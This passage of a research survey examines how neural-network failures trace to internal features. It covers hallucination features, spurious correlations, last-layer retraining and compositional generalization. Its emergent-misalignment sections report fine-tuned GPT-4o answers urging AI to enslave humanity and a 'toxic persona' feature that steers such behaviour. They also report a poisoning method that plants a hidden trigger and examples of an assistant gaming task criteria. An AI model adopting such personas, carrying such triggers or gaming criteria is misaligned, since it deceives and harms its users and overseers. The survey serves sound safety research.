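These interventions caused refusals and invented answers, whereas *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced an invented answer that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave without intervention. The model has a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations, and features for known names inhibit them. The model therefore answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but apologizes when asked about an obscure name. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that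 he did not write. Several of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features substantially, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused.

The known-name features were faulty only if they represent "the answer is known". If they represent "this name is familiar", their activation was correct, because Karpathy is well known for his work in deep learning. Ferrando and colleagues' definition doesn't settle which they represent, since a model could recall two facts about a researcher and none of his papers. A better test would keep the name fixed and vary the question. If the features are equally active whether or not the model can answer, they track familiarity, and the error lies in treating familiarity with the name as knowledge of the answer.

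Some evidence also suggests that these features are only part of the cause. Lindsey and colleagues could not make the model refuse the question about Jordan by activating its "unknown name" features, and generally needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity. Ferrando and colleagues steered with vectors about twice as long as the activations they were changing. They also looked for features that separate right from wrong answers when a chat model attempts a reply. The best one in a 2-billion-parameter model scored 73.2 on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100, so it would miss many errors.

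### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrow set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, which they call emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's summary of their January 2026 *Nature* article, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. Insecure code alone is not enough to produce the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not arise when the insecure code was presented as educational, or when the code was secure.

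In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the internal cause. They first showed that fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. They then compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning, using 44 questions likely to bring out misbehaviour. From a dictionary of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly.

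The strongest of the ten is usually active on the speech of morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. They propose that a model learns to represent many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens a malicious character because that character makes such outputs more likely. On this account, the model then shows the character's other behaviour too.

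The finding has held up in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open-weight models. This induced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and lowered the rates of misaligned models almost to their original levels. Wang and colleagues also describe work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, who used no dictionary and instead subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

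The models' behaviour also suggests a common cause. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% on unrelated prompts for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. The researchers also took pairs of answers written by the medical model, one aligned and one misaligned, and measured how fine-tuning changed each model's preference between the same two answers. All three models shifted towards the misaligned answer on nine of ten held-out pairs, and their average shifts were almost the same. Ten pairs is a small sample, and models can behave alike for different internal reasons.

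Wang and colleagues may not have found the cause of the behaviour, because they searched for features that control it, and the editing experiments on Alpaca-7B showed how easily such a search finds something that controls a behaviour without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) partly answers this objection by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned model existed and comparing their effects with those of random directions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning predict how aligned its answers will be afterwards. Both results fit the view that fine-tuning strengthens something already present.

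Casademunt and colleagues apply a stricter test by ablating chosen directions during fine-tuning. Ablating the persona directions should prevent much of the misbehaviour if training normally produces it through them, but the model should still learn it some other way if the directions are only a convenient way to control it.

However, Wang and colleagues found that no single feature matched the mixture of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models. When they turned up the toxic persona feature, the model recommended more illegal acts but made no more factual errors. Turning up a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

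The method of fine-tuning matters too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code either by adjusting all its weights or with LoRA, which trains a small addition to them. The model gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time after LoRA and 0.34% after full fine-tuning. LoRA also moved the activations towards a persona direction, with a cosine of 0.11, while full fine-tuning moved them away, with a cosine of −0.10. The signs of the cosines support the persona explanation, but the persona direction accounts for only about 1% of the squared length of the LoRA shift.

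Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment with a little more training. After 35 steps, 0.1% of answers were misaligned when the model was retrained on secure code, and 0.5% when it was retrained on correct health advice. On a broader set of tests, some misbehaviour was still above its original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training in another domain seems mostly to stop the bad behaviour from spreading, and to do less to remove what the model originally learned.

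*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical about the whole phenomenon. Its researchers also saw models recover almost at once, but largely because the training responses differed in length. Once they evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. They found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. It is unclear whether response length affected OpenAI's results, but the study is a good reason to check before attributing those results to a feature.

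### When the cause in the data is a combination

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origins of their persona features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad, but their tests showed no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

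In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found conditions in which clean data strengthens the effect of poisoned data. They instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pass on a trait to another copy of itself through such data. A copy fine-tuned on these "poisoned" lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so extra training does not explain the result. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers.

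They found a smaller effect with misalignment. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criterion for a task under a special instruction to do so. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. After training on poisoned examples alone, 6.7% of answers under the special instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only a fifth of the examples were poisoned and the total number stayed the same, the rate rose to 15.7%. That model's rate under the ordinary instruction was 4.5%, so a test using only that instruction would have missed the problem.

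Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression that has two input features, one for the task and one for the trigger, which in the first experiment is the name Michael. In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so the trait could belong to either. Training favours the task, because it is the larger feature and a smaller change to its weight is enough. An ordinary conversation contains the trigger but not the task, so nothing shows. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. The share of the trait that appears in conversations with the trigger is then

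L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 with the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76.

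The constants are illustrative, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% does not confirm the formula. Changing the conditions is a better test, and the formula gives the right pattern there. When general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, the model gave no German answers, as the formula predicts for q near 0. The formula does not explain why a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

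In the German experiment, neither dataset has any effect by itself, so the whole 72 points come from their interaction. A search that tested the datasets separately would attribute the failure to neither. Inside the network, though, the cause may be as simple as a connection from "Michael" to "answer in German", which researchers could find and cut. Tracing a failure to training data can therefore give a different answer from tracing it to internal features.

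### A convincing feature that failed its controls

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026), a small study of the early language model GPT-2 small, shows how persuasive a wrong attribution can be. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave the model 300 sentences of the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". It got 79.7% right. They then compared the activity of 24,576 SAE features on the 61 failures and the 239 successes.

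One feature was on average 56 times more active on the failures. An automatically generated label linked it to cryptographic keys, and the feature was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of the sentences with that object and on 7.5% of the rest. This looked like a clear example of a faulty feature, one that responded to ordinary keys as if they were encryption keys and so disrupted the model's choice of name.

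But removing the feature did not help. The model got 3 of the 45 sentences about keys right before the removal and 2 after it. The dictionary was also not needed to predict failures, since a classifier using the raw activations did as well as one using the 100 most predictive features (0.929 and 0.927, where 1 is perfect). When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated the sentences again with four other random seeds, at least 75% of those about keys still failed, but different features ranked highest.

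They call the result mixed. The trouble with "the keys" is real, but this feature failed to explain it. The damage may occur in an earlier layer, or several features may cause it together. They removed only one feature at one layer, so they have not ruled out a local cause. Among the 19 failures that did not involve keys, they found only weak differences and no clear explanation.

### The choice of cases

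In most of the successful cases, researchers could compare the failure with a close counterpart, such as the same question without the harmful sentence or the same model before fine-tuning. The behaviour was already known and easy to score. Most of the features also influence a general mode of response, such as refusing, admitting ignorance or speaking as a villain. One direction could plausibly control such a mode, but there is less reason to expect a single direction to cause an error in matching colours to shapes.

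Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the relevant features were likely to be among those that changed most prominently. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases "a biased sample", so readers who see only those cases will overestimate how often the method works.

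Even the figure of a quarter is not a success rate for tracing failures, because the model handled many of those prompts correctly. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to choose a set of failures before looking inside the model, try to repair each one, and count those they could not repair through a small set of features. Moghadasi and Ghaderi came closest to this by starting from whatever errors the model made, but the one repair they attempted failed. Their main analysis took about twenty minutes on a laptop, so computing time does not prevent a larger count, at least for small models.

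## Useful features that the output misweights or ignores

Marks and colleagues repaired their professor-and-nurse classifier by removing gender features that were probably accurate. Researchers can also repair such a classifier by changing how much each feature affects the output instead of removing any. If that works, the network already had the necessary information.

### How a readout goes wrong

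The last layer of a classifier is usually a weighted sum. If φ(x) is the list of feature values that the earlier layers compute for an input x, the score is

y = w · φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds (positive score) from landbirds (negative score). It has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land, and its readout is the weights w on these features. With a weight of 1 on the bird and 1.5 on the background, a waterbird on a lake scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. A waterbird in a forest scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the network misclassifies it as a landbird, even though both features are correct in both pictures. With refitted weights of 1 and 0.1, the same features give 1.1 on the lake and 0.9 in the forest, so both birds are classified correctly.

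The original weights may have been right for the training data. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) study data with an invariant feature, which agrees with the label equally often in every data set, and a spurious feature, whose agreement with the label varies. In one of their examples, the invariant feature is right 75% of the time, while the spurious one is right 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in another. If the sets are equally large, the spurious feature is right 85% of the time overall. The best weight for each feature is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 for the invariant feature and ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 for the spurious one. The ratio between these weights is close to the one in the bird example. In data where the spurious feature is right only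 half the time, its best weight is ln 1 = 0.

Chen and colleagues proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, standard training strengthens both the useful feature and the spurious one, but strengthens the spurious one more at every step. A network can therefore fail on unfamiliar inputs even though it contains the feature that would have given the right answer.

A spurious feature can gain weight even when a better one is available. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), this happens early in training. The updates then shrink as the errors do, so removing the weight can take exponentially long. In one test, the researchers added a channel to images of handwritten digits that was either fully on or fully off, then duplicated some images so that the channel and the digit tended to go together. The network relied more on the channel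 as a result, although the duplicates contained nothing new.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested how much of the problem lies in the readout. They trained networks normally, froze the features, and replaced the readout with one fitted on a small dataset in which each combination of label and spurious property (each "group") was equally common. One benchmark was Waterbirds, a set of photographed birds pasted onto land or water scenes. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images have a background that doesn't match the bird. The table gives accuracy in the group the network handles worst, and average accuracy weighted by how common each group is in training.

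| Dataset and task | Spurious property | Worst group, before → after (%) | Average, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA: blond or not | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

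The average fell every time, which makes sense if the spurious property was useful on most of the training data.

A refitted readout is a kind of probe, so its success shows only that the information was present. Two other results from Waterbirds are better evidence that the original network used the bird and gave the background too much weight. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the original network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% with no retraining. Even a network trained without any mismatched birds went from 38.4% to 94%. The network's scores for a picture were also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This means the two interacted little, so the failure fits the definition of a misweighted feature well.

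Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why the method works, since earlier researchers had reported gains even when the retraining data was as unbalanced as the original. They varied the balance of the training and retraining data and found that retraining helped substantially only when the retraining data was better balanced. Worst-group accuracy was then close to that of a whole network trained on data as balanced as the retraining data. This supports the view that the features were sound, because relearning them on better data added little. It also means that the repair depends on information from outside the network, either data in which the spurious property no longer predicts the label or a substitute such as extra weight on the examples that the network gets wrong.

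For some failures, such as image networks' preference for texture over shape, the readout is only part of the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a standard network on pictures whose original texture had been replaced. This raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0% on images where shape and texture conflict. Training the whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%.

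### Information lost before the last layer

Retraining the last layer can't recover information that the earlier layers have discarded. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports a test on images that pair a handwritten digit with a photograph. The network had to classify the photograph, but in training the digit predicted the class perfectly. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, well short of the baseline of 87.75%. The network could still distinguish broad categories, such as vehicles and animals, 96.83% of the time, so it seems to have lost mainly the finer distinctions.

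Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, searched earlier layers for information missing from the last set of features. They froze published networks and fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer. When they fitted these classifiers only on familiar data, the best earlier layer had higher worst-group accuracy than the last set of features: 87.1% against 79.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% against 56.0% on CelebA, and 46.0% against 20.8% on MultiCelebA, a harder version of CelebA. However, they used some unfamiliar data to choose the layer.

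When the weights were fitted on plenty of unfamiliar data, the gap on Waterbirds nearly vanished (94.0% against 93.9%). The final features there still contained the information, but fitting on familiar data had weighted them poorly. The best earlier layer still led by 6.3 percentage points on MultiCelebA and by 16.8 on coloured digits, which suggests that the later layers had lost some of the information. In vision transformers the differences were small, from −0.2 to +1.3 points.

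Uselis and Oh suggest that earlier layers transfer better because unfamiliar inputs change them less. For each group of images, they compared the distance between training and test activations with the distances among the training activations. In the rare groups, training and test activations were furthest apart at the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, addressed a similar loss of information in later layers by refitting the readout on selected features from every layer. This significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

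Retraining gives mixed results on less artificial data. Chen and colleagues tested it on datasets from WILDS, a collection of realistic distribution shifts. Scores rose from 55.5% to 77.3% on toxic comments and from 33.6% to 42.0% on satellite images, but fell from 28.2 to 23.2 on wildlife photographs and from 51.1% to 48.0% on product reviews. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found that retraining helped on medical images but left some reliance on spurious properties. The researchers could not tell whether the method had chosen the wrong neurons or the network had never learned the medical features well enough.

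Whether such a failure counts as misweighting depends partly on where one divides the network into features and readout. If layer 5 represents hair colour accurately and the last layer does not, the final feature is faulty. But one could also treat everything after layer 5 as a large nonlinear readout, in which case the readout fails to use an accurate feature. Either way, the repair has to start from layer 5.

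### Features that change with the background

Waterbirds is a relatively easy test of the features, because lakes and forests are both common in the training data and only some of their pairings with birds are rare. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied inputs that are themselves less familiar. They took robust "teacher" networks, such as CLIP, an image model that performs unusually well on new kinds of pictures, and trained a new "student" of the same design to reproduce each teacher's activations on the training images.

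The students performed about as well as their teachers on familiar images, but on unfamiliar versions of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the teachers. They did even worse on two other datasets. Good features on familiar inputs therefore don't guarantee good features elsewhere. But Zhang and colleagues fitted all their readouts on familiar data, so they did not test whether refitting a readout on unfamiliar images would have closed more of the gap.

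Zhang and colleagues propose a mechanism that does not need a spurious correlation. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. During training, such a neuron becomes active mainly for one class, such as waterbirds. Each update then adds to its weights a little of everything in the waterbird pictures, including background properties that are just as common with landbirds. The landbird pictures would cancel this addition, but the neuron is inactive on them, so they produce no update. Zhang and colleagues proved that this happens in a two-layer ReLU network and that the contributions cancel in a linear network.

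Suppose the resulting neuron computes max(0, bird + background). With a bird signal of 0.6 and a familiar background that contributes 0.5, it outputs 1.1. If an unfamiliar background contributes −0.8, the sum is −0.2 and the neuron outputs 0. Changing the readout weight cannot fix this, because any weight times zero is zero. The feature itself is faulty, since the neuron is inactive even though the bird is present. The evidence for this mechanism in large networks is less direct. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that neurons in the student networks distinguished less sharply between classes on unfamiliar images.

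### Hazards that a probe found and the model missed

In a language model, a feature can affect the answer through many layers and hundreds of words, so researchers can't simply refit one weighted sum. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could correct a model's answers by changing its activations instead. They gave two models 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction, and asked them to identify hazards and recommend action. Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). A linear probe on its activations scored a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time (an AUROC of 98.2%).

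They then tried four ways of using internal information to correct the missed hazards. Steerling-8B, the other model, has a built-in layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, which they turned up or down. In Qwen, they held 20 hazard-related SAE features at their average level in the hazards the model had caught. The other two methods, which they call activation patching and truthfulness steering, each added a vector to Qwen's activations. The table shows how many missed hazards each method corrected and how many caught hazards it lost.

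| Model and intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts turned off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to a high normal level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: SAE features fixed | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
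| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: truthfulness steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: truthfulness steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards and that current methods cannot reliably turn it into correct answers. The claim about current methods describes their results fairly, but the claim of near-perfect knowledge is doubtful for several reasons.

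The probe's score may partly reflect who wrote the cases. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether a physician had written the text would have an AUROC of about 83%. Basu and colleagues do not report probe results for each source separately, so they did not control for this. Their overall AUROC of 98.2% limits how much the source could explain. It means that the probe wrongly ranks about 660 of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazard and a harmless case. Even if all 660 were among the 8,976 pairs in which physicians wrote both cases, the probe would still rank about 93% of those correctly, so it must have detected more than the source. For the 2,256 pairs in which both cases were real messages, which include only 12 hazards, the same calculation guarantees only about 71%.

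A more serious problem is that the probe depended little on the model's processing. Its AUROC was already 96.4% at the earliest layer tested. Basu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the words in a message, so the probe could probably do well by learning which words are typical of hazards. The probe had also learned from labelled cases what the physicians counted as a hazard. The model, by contrast, was asked to look for a "clinical hazard", and that term could reasonably be read as excluding at least 37 of the hazards, which concerned privacy or failure to take prescribed medicine.

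The 45% is also too low. Basu and colleagues scored the answers by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed advice that the care coordinator should contact the patient's doctor. With a better search, Qwen's measured detection rate rises to 72.9%, and the number of missed hazards falls from 79 to 39. About half of the errors that the interventions were supposed to correct may not have been errors, and some "corrections" may only have changed the wording. The stated gap of 53 percentage points is also an AUROC minus a detection rate, which measure different things. Under the original scoring, the probe classified 96% of all cases correctly and the model 70%.

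The interventions were also weaker tests than their number suggests, because activation patching and truthfulness steering were essentially the same method. Both added the difference between the model's average activations on caught and missed hazards, in neighbouring layers. At strength 5 they had net gains of 11 and 10 cases, while a random direction had a net loss of 6, so the direction seems to carry something useful. But Basu and colleagues counted changes only among the hazards. The results for the 256 harmless cases matter too, because a vector that made the model flag every case as hazardous would get a perfect score on the hazards alone.

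The SAE result is weak evidence about whether the model ignores its hazard features. Basu and colleagues trained the dictionary on the same 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, far too many for a sparse description. The intervention changed twenty features, a small fraction of those active. Fixing random features also had no effect, and neither did doubling the intervention's strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the intervention may equally have been too small to matter or have failed to work as intended. They could have checked by using the same procedure on a feature already known to control the output.

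For Steerling, the concepts were almost always near zero and barely differed between caught and missed hazards, so the researchers had little to amplify. Turning off random concepts corrected more hazards than turning off the relevant ones, which looks like the effect of disturbing the model in general.

Researchers showed that the original Waterbirds network would use the bird feature once the background was gone. The triage study has no comparable result. Apart from the SAE experiment, nobody amplified the direction in Qwen that separates hazards from harmless cases, which would test whether the model gives it too little weight. The truthfulness vector was only moderately aligned with that direction (cosine 0.50).

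### Information without a lever

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) provides a better-controlled example from medical exam questions. Liu examined the wrong answers Llama-3.1-8B gave to questions it usually answered correctly over ten attempts. A probe distinguished these errors from errors on other questions with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, and the model's accuracy barely changed. Steering for refusal with the same code worked, so a bug is an unlikely explanation.

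The signal seems to overlap with the activity the model needs to answer at all. About 88% of the direction for these errors coincided with a general direction separating right answers from wrong ones. Deleting the information the probe used lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while ten random deletions made almost no difference. The signal was nearly absent at the end of the question, where a probe scored 54.4% against 50% for guessing, and became readable only after the model had written out its reasoning. The model can therefore hardly be said to have ignored the signal when it made the mistake. Liu could still use a related probe to decide which finished answers to withhold, though it was only moderately reliable, with an AUROC of 0.610 on new questions.

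Sometimes a model reaches the right decision but fails to produce the exact output needed to carry it out. *ASA* (2026) examines models that can call external tools, such as a search engine. A probe can detect almost perfectly whether a request needs a tool, yet the models do not reliably call one. To call a tool, a model has to produce a particular string followed by correctly formatted data, and one wrong token can make the call fail. A model could therefore have an accurate "tool needed" feature, give it ample weight, and still fail, in which case the repair would have to target the steps that produce the format.

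## Known parts that fail in new combinations

A network can respond correctly to "red" and "square" in familiar combinations and still misjudge a red square. Cognitive scientists argued about such failures decades before anyone looked for features inside a language model.

### Systematicity and binding

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, observe that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity. Someone who had only memorized sentences from a phrase book could know either one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by saying that speakers build both sentences from the same parts, each of which means about the same thing wherever it occurs. They argue that thought is systematic too, so mental representations must also have reusable parts.

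Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a neural network of the kind researchers then proposed. One proposal gave each pairing of a person and a role its own feature, such as "John-agent" or "the-girl-patient". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that "John-agent" is then no more closely related to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle". It would therefore be a coincidence that anyone who can think of John doing something to the girl can also think of the girl doing it to John.

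Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, described how a network could have reusable parts, and *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) develops the method. It treats each element of a structure as a filler f and each position as a role r, and gives both a vector. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a grid of numbers that contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r. A whole structure is the sum of its pairs:

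representation = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Suppose that John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of loved one is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences look like this:

| Sentence | Fillers simply added | Tensor products added |
|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | (4, 3) | rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) |
| The girl loves John | (4, 3) | rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) |

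The grid preserves who loves whom, which simple addition loses. To find the lover in the first sentence, multiply each row by the lover role: 1×1 + 3×0 = 1 and 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, which gives (1, 2), or John. Multiplying by the role itself works here because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Other sets of role vectors need an adjusted multiplier, which recovers the filler exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. John has the same vector in both sentences, so a network that can build one grid has all the vectors required to build the other. The same scheme would keep each colour with its shape in a scene with a red circle and a blue square.

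In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) presents a dilemma for network theories. If the theories can't explain systematicity, they are inadequate, and if they explain it by implementing a symbolic language of thought, they are not an alternative to one. Someone tracing a failure can accept either conclusion, but needs to know whether trained networks have reusable parts. The tensor product shows only that networks can have them.

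### SCAN and the word "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested networks on SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands to translate into actions. These are three of them:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

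The networks were recurrent, meaning they read a command one word at a time. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% still gave about 93% accuracy. But the test commands closely resembled the training ones, so a network could do well by combining familiar fragments.

Two other tests were much harder. In the first, the networks trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and were tested on commands that need 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. Giving it the correct length raised its accuracy to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point was only part of the problem. In the second, the training data contained "jump" only as a command by itself, but used the other verbs in every kind of command. The networks failed badly when tested on commands such as "jump twice".

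*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes this failure to real biases in the training data. "Jump" never appears beside another word in that data, so a network that treats it as a standalone word has learned something true of the data. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks later did better on SCAN, but their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. If so, no single broken rule would explain the errors.

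Lake and Baroni (2023) have since solved the "jump" test in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used standard transformer components but changed the training, giving the network a long series of small tasks, each with a few worked examples and a new command to carry out. For SCAN, they reshuffled the meanings of words from task to task. Memorizing word meanings doesn't help with such tasks, so the network has to learn to take each meaning from the examples and use it in the new command. The table compares this network's errors with those of a transformer trained in the ordinary way. COGS is a similar benchmark in which the network translates English sentences into logical formulas.

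| Test | Errors, ordinary training (%) | Errors, meta-learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN: "jump" in new commands | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN: "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN: "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| COGS: words in new uses | 6.08 | 0.87 |

Transformers can therefore treat "jump" as a reusable part, but ordinary training on SCAN does not teach them to. The new method still failed on every command in the length test and on all three of the new sentence structures in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the items within the task are new.

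### A circuit that recombines parts

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, worked out how a small transformer solves a task of this kind. A prompt might contain the question "B S A", the definitions "A = red", "B = blue" and "D = pink", and the example "A S D = pink red". The example implies that S swaps the two colours, so the answer is "red blue". The model got 98% of 2,000 new prompts right. Its attention heads do the work in five steps:

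1. Each symbol in the definitions attends to its copy in the question and picks up the copy's position. A gets "third" and B gets "first".
2. Each colour attends to its symbol and picks up the same label, so red gets "third" and blue gets "first".
3. In the example, each colour on the right attends to its symbol on the left and picks up the symbol's position there. Pink gets "third", because D is third in "A S D", and red gets "first".
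4. The part of the model that writes the answer reads the example's colours in order. It starts with pink and picks up "third".
5. An output head looks for the colour whose position in the question is "third", finds red and copies it. The next round picks up "first" and copies blue.

The positions work like roles and the colours like fillers. No step in the circuit depends on which colour is paired with which symbol, so the circuit can handle pairings that were absent from training.

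Tang and colleagues checked these steps by replacing the outputs of heads with their averages. Doing this to both the step 1 head and a similar head removed the position labels that step 2 passes on. Doing it to the step 2 heads disrupted the labels that the output head depends on. Step 3 uses two heads, one that finds the colour's symbol and one that finds S, and the model presumably compares the two positions. Removing either head disrupted the labels, while keeping only these two encoder heads preserved them.

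They also predicted that, if the output head matches positions, swapping the position information of A and B in step 1 would make it attend to blue instead of red, and it did. In effect, they had created a faulty feature and correctly predicted the attention error that followed.

This shift in attention did not give Tang and colleagues full control of the answer, because other heads perform a similar function. The model has only four layers, and its test prompts had the same form as its training prompts. Tang and colleagues explain how the model succeeds, but not why it got 2% of the prompts wrong.

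### High accuracy without the expected parts

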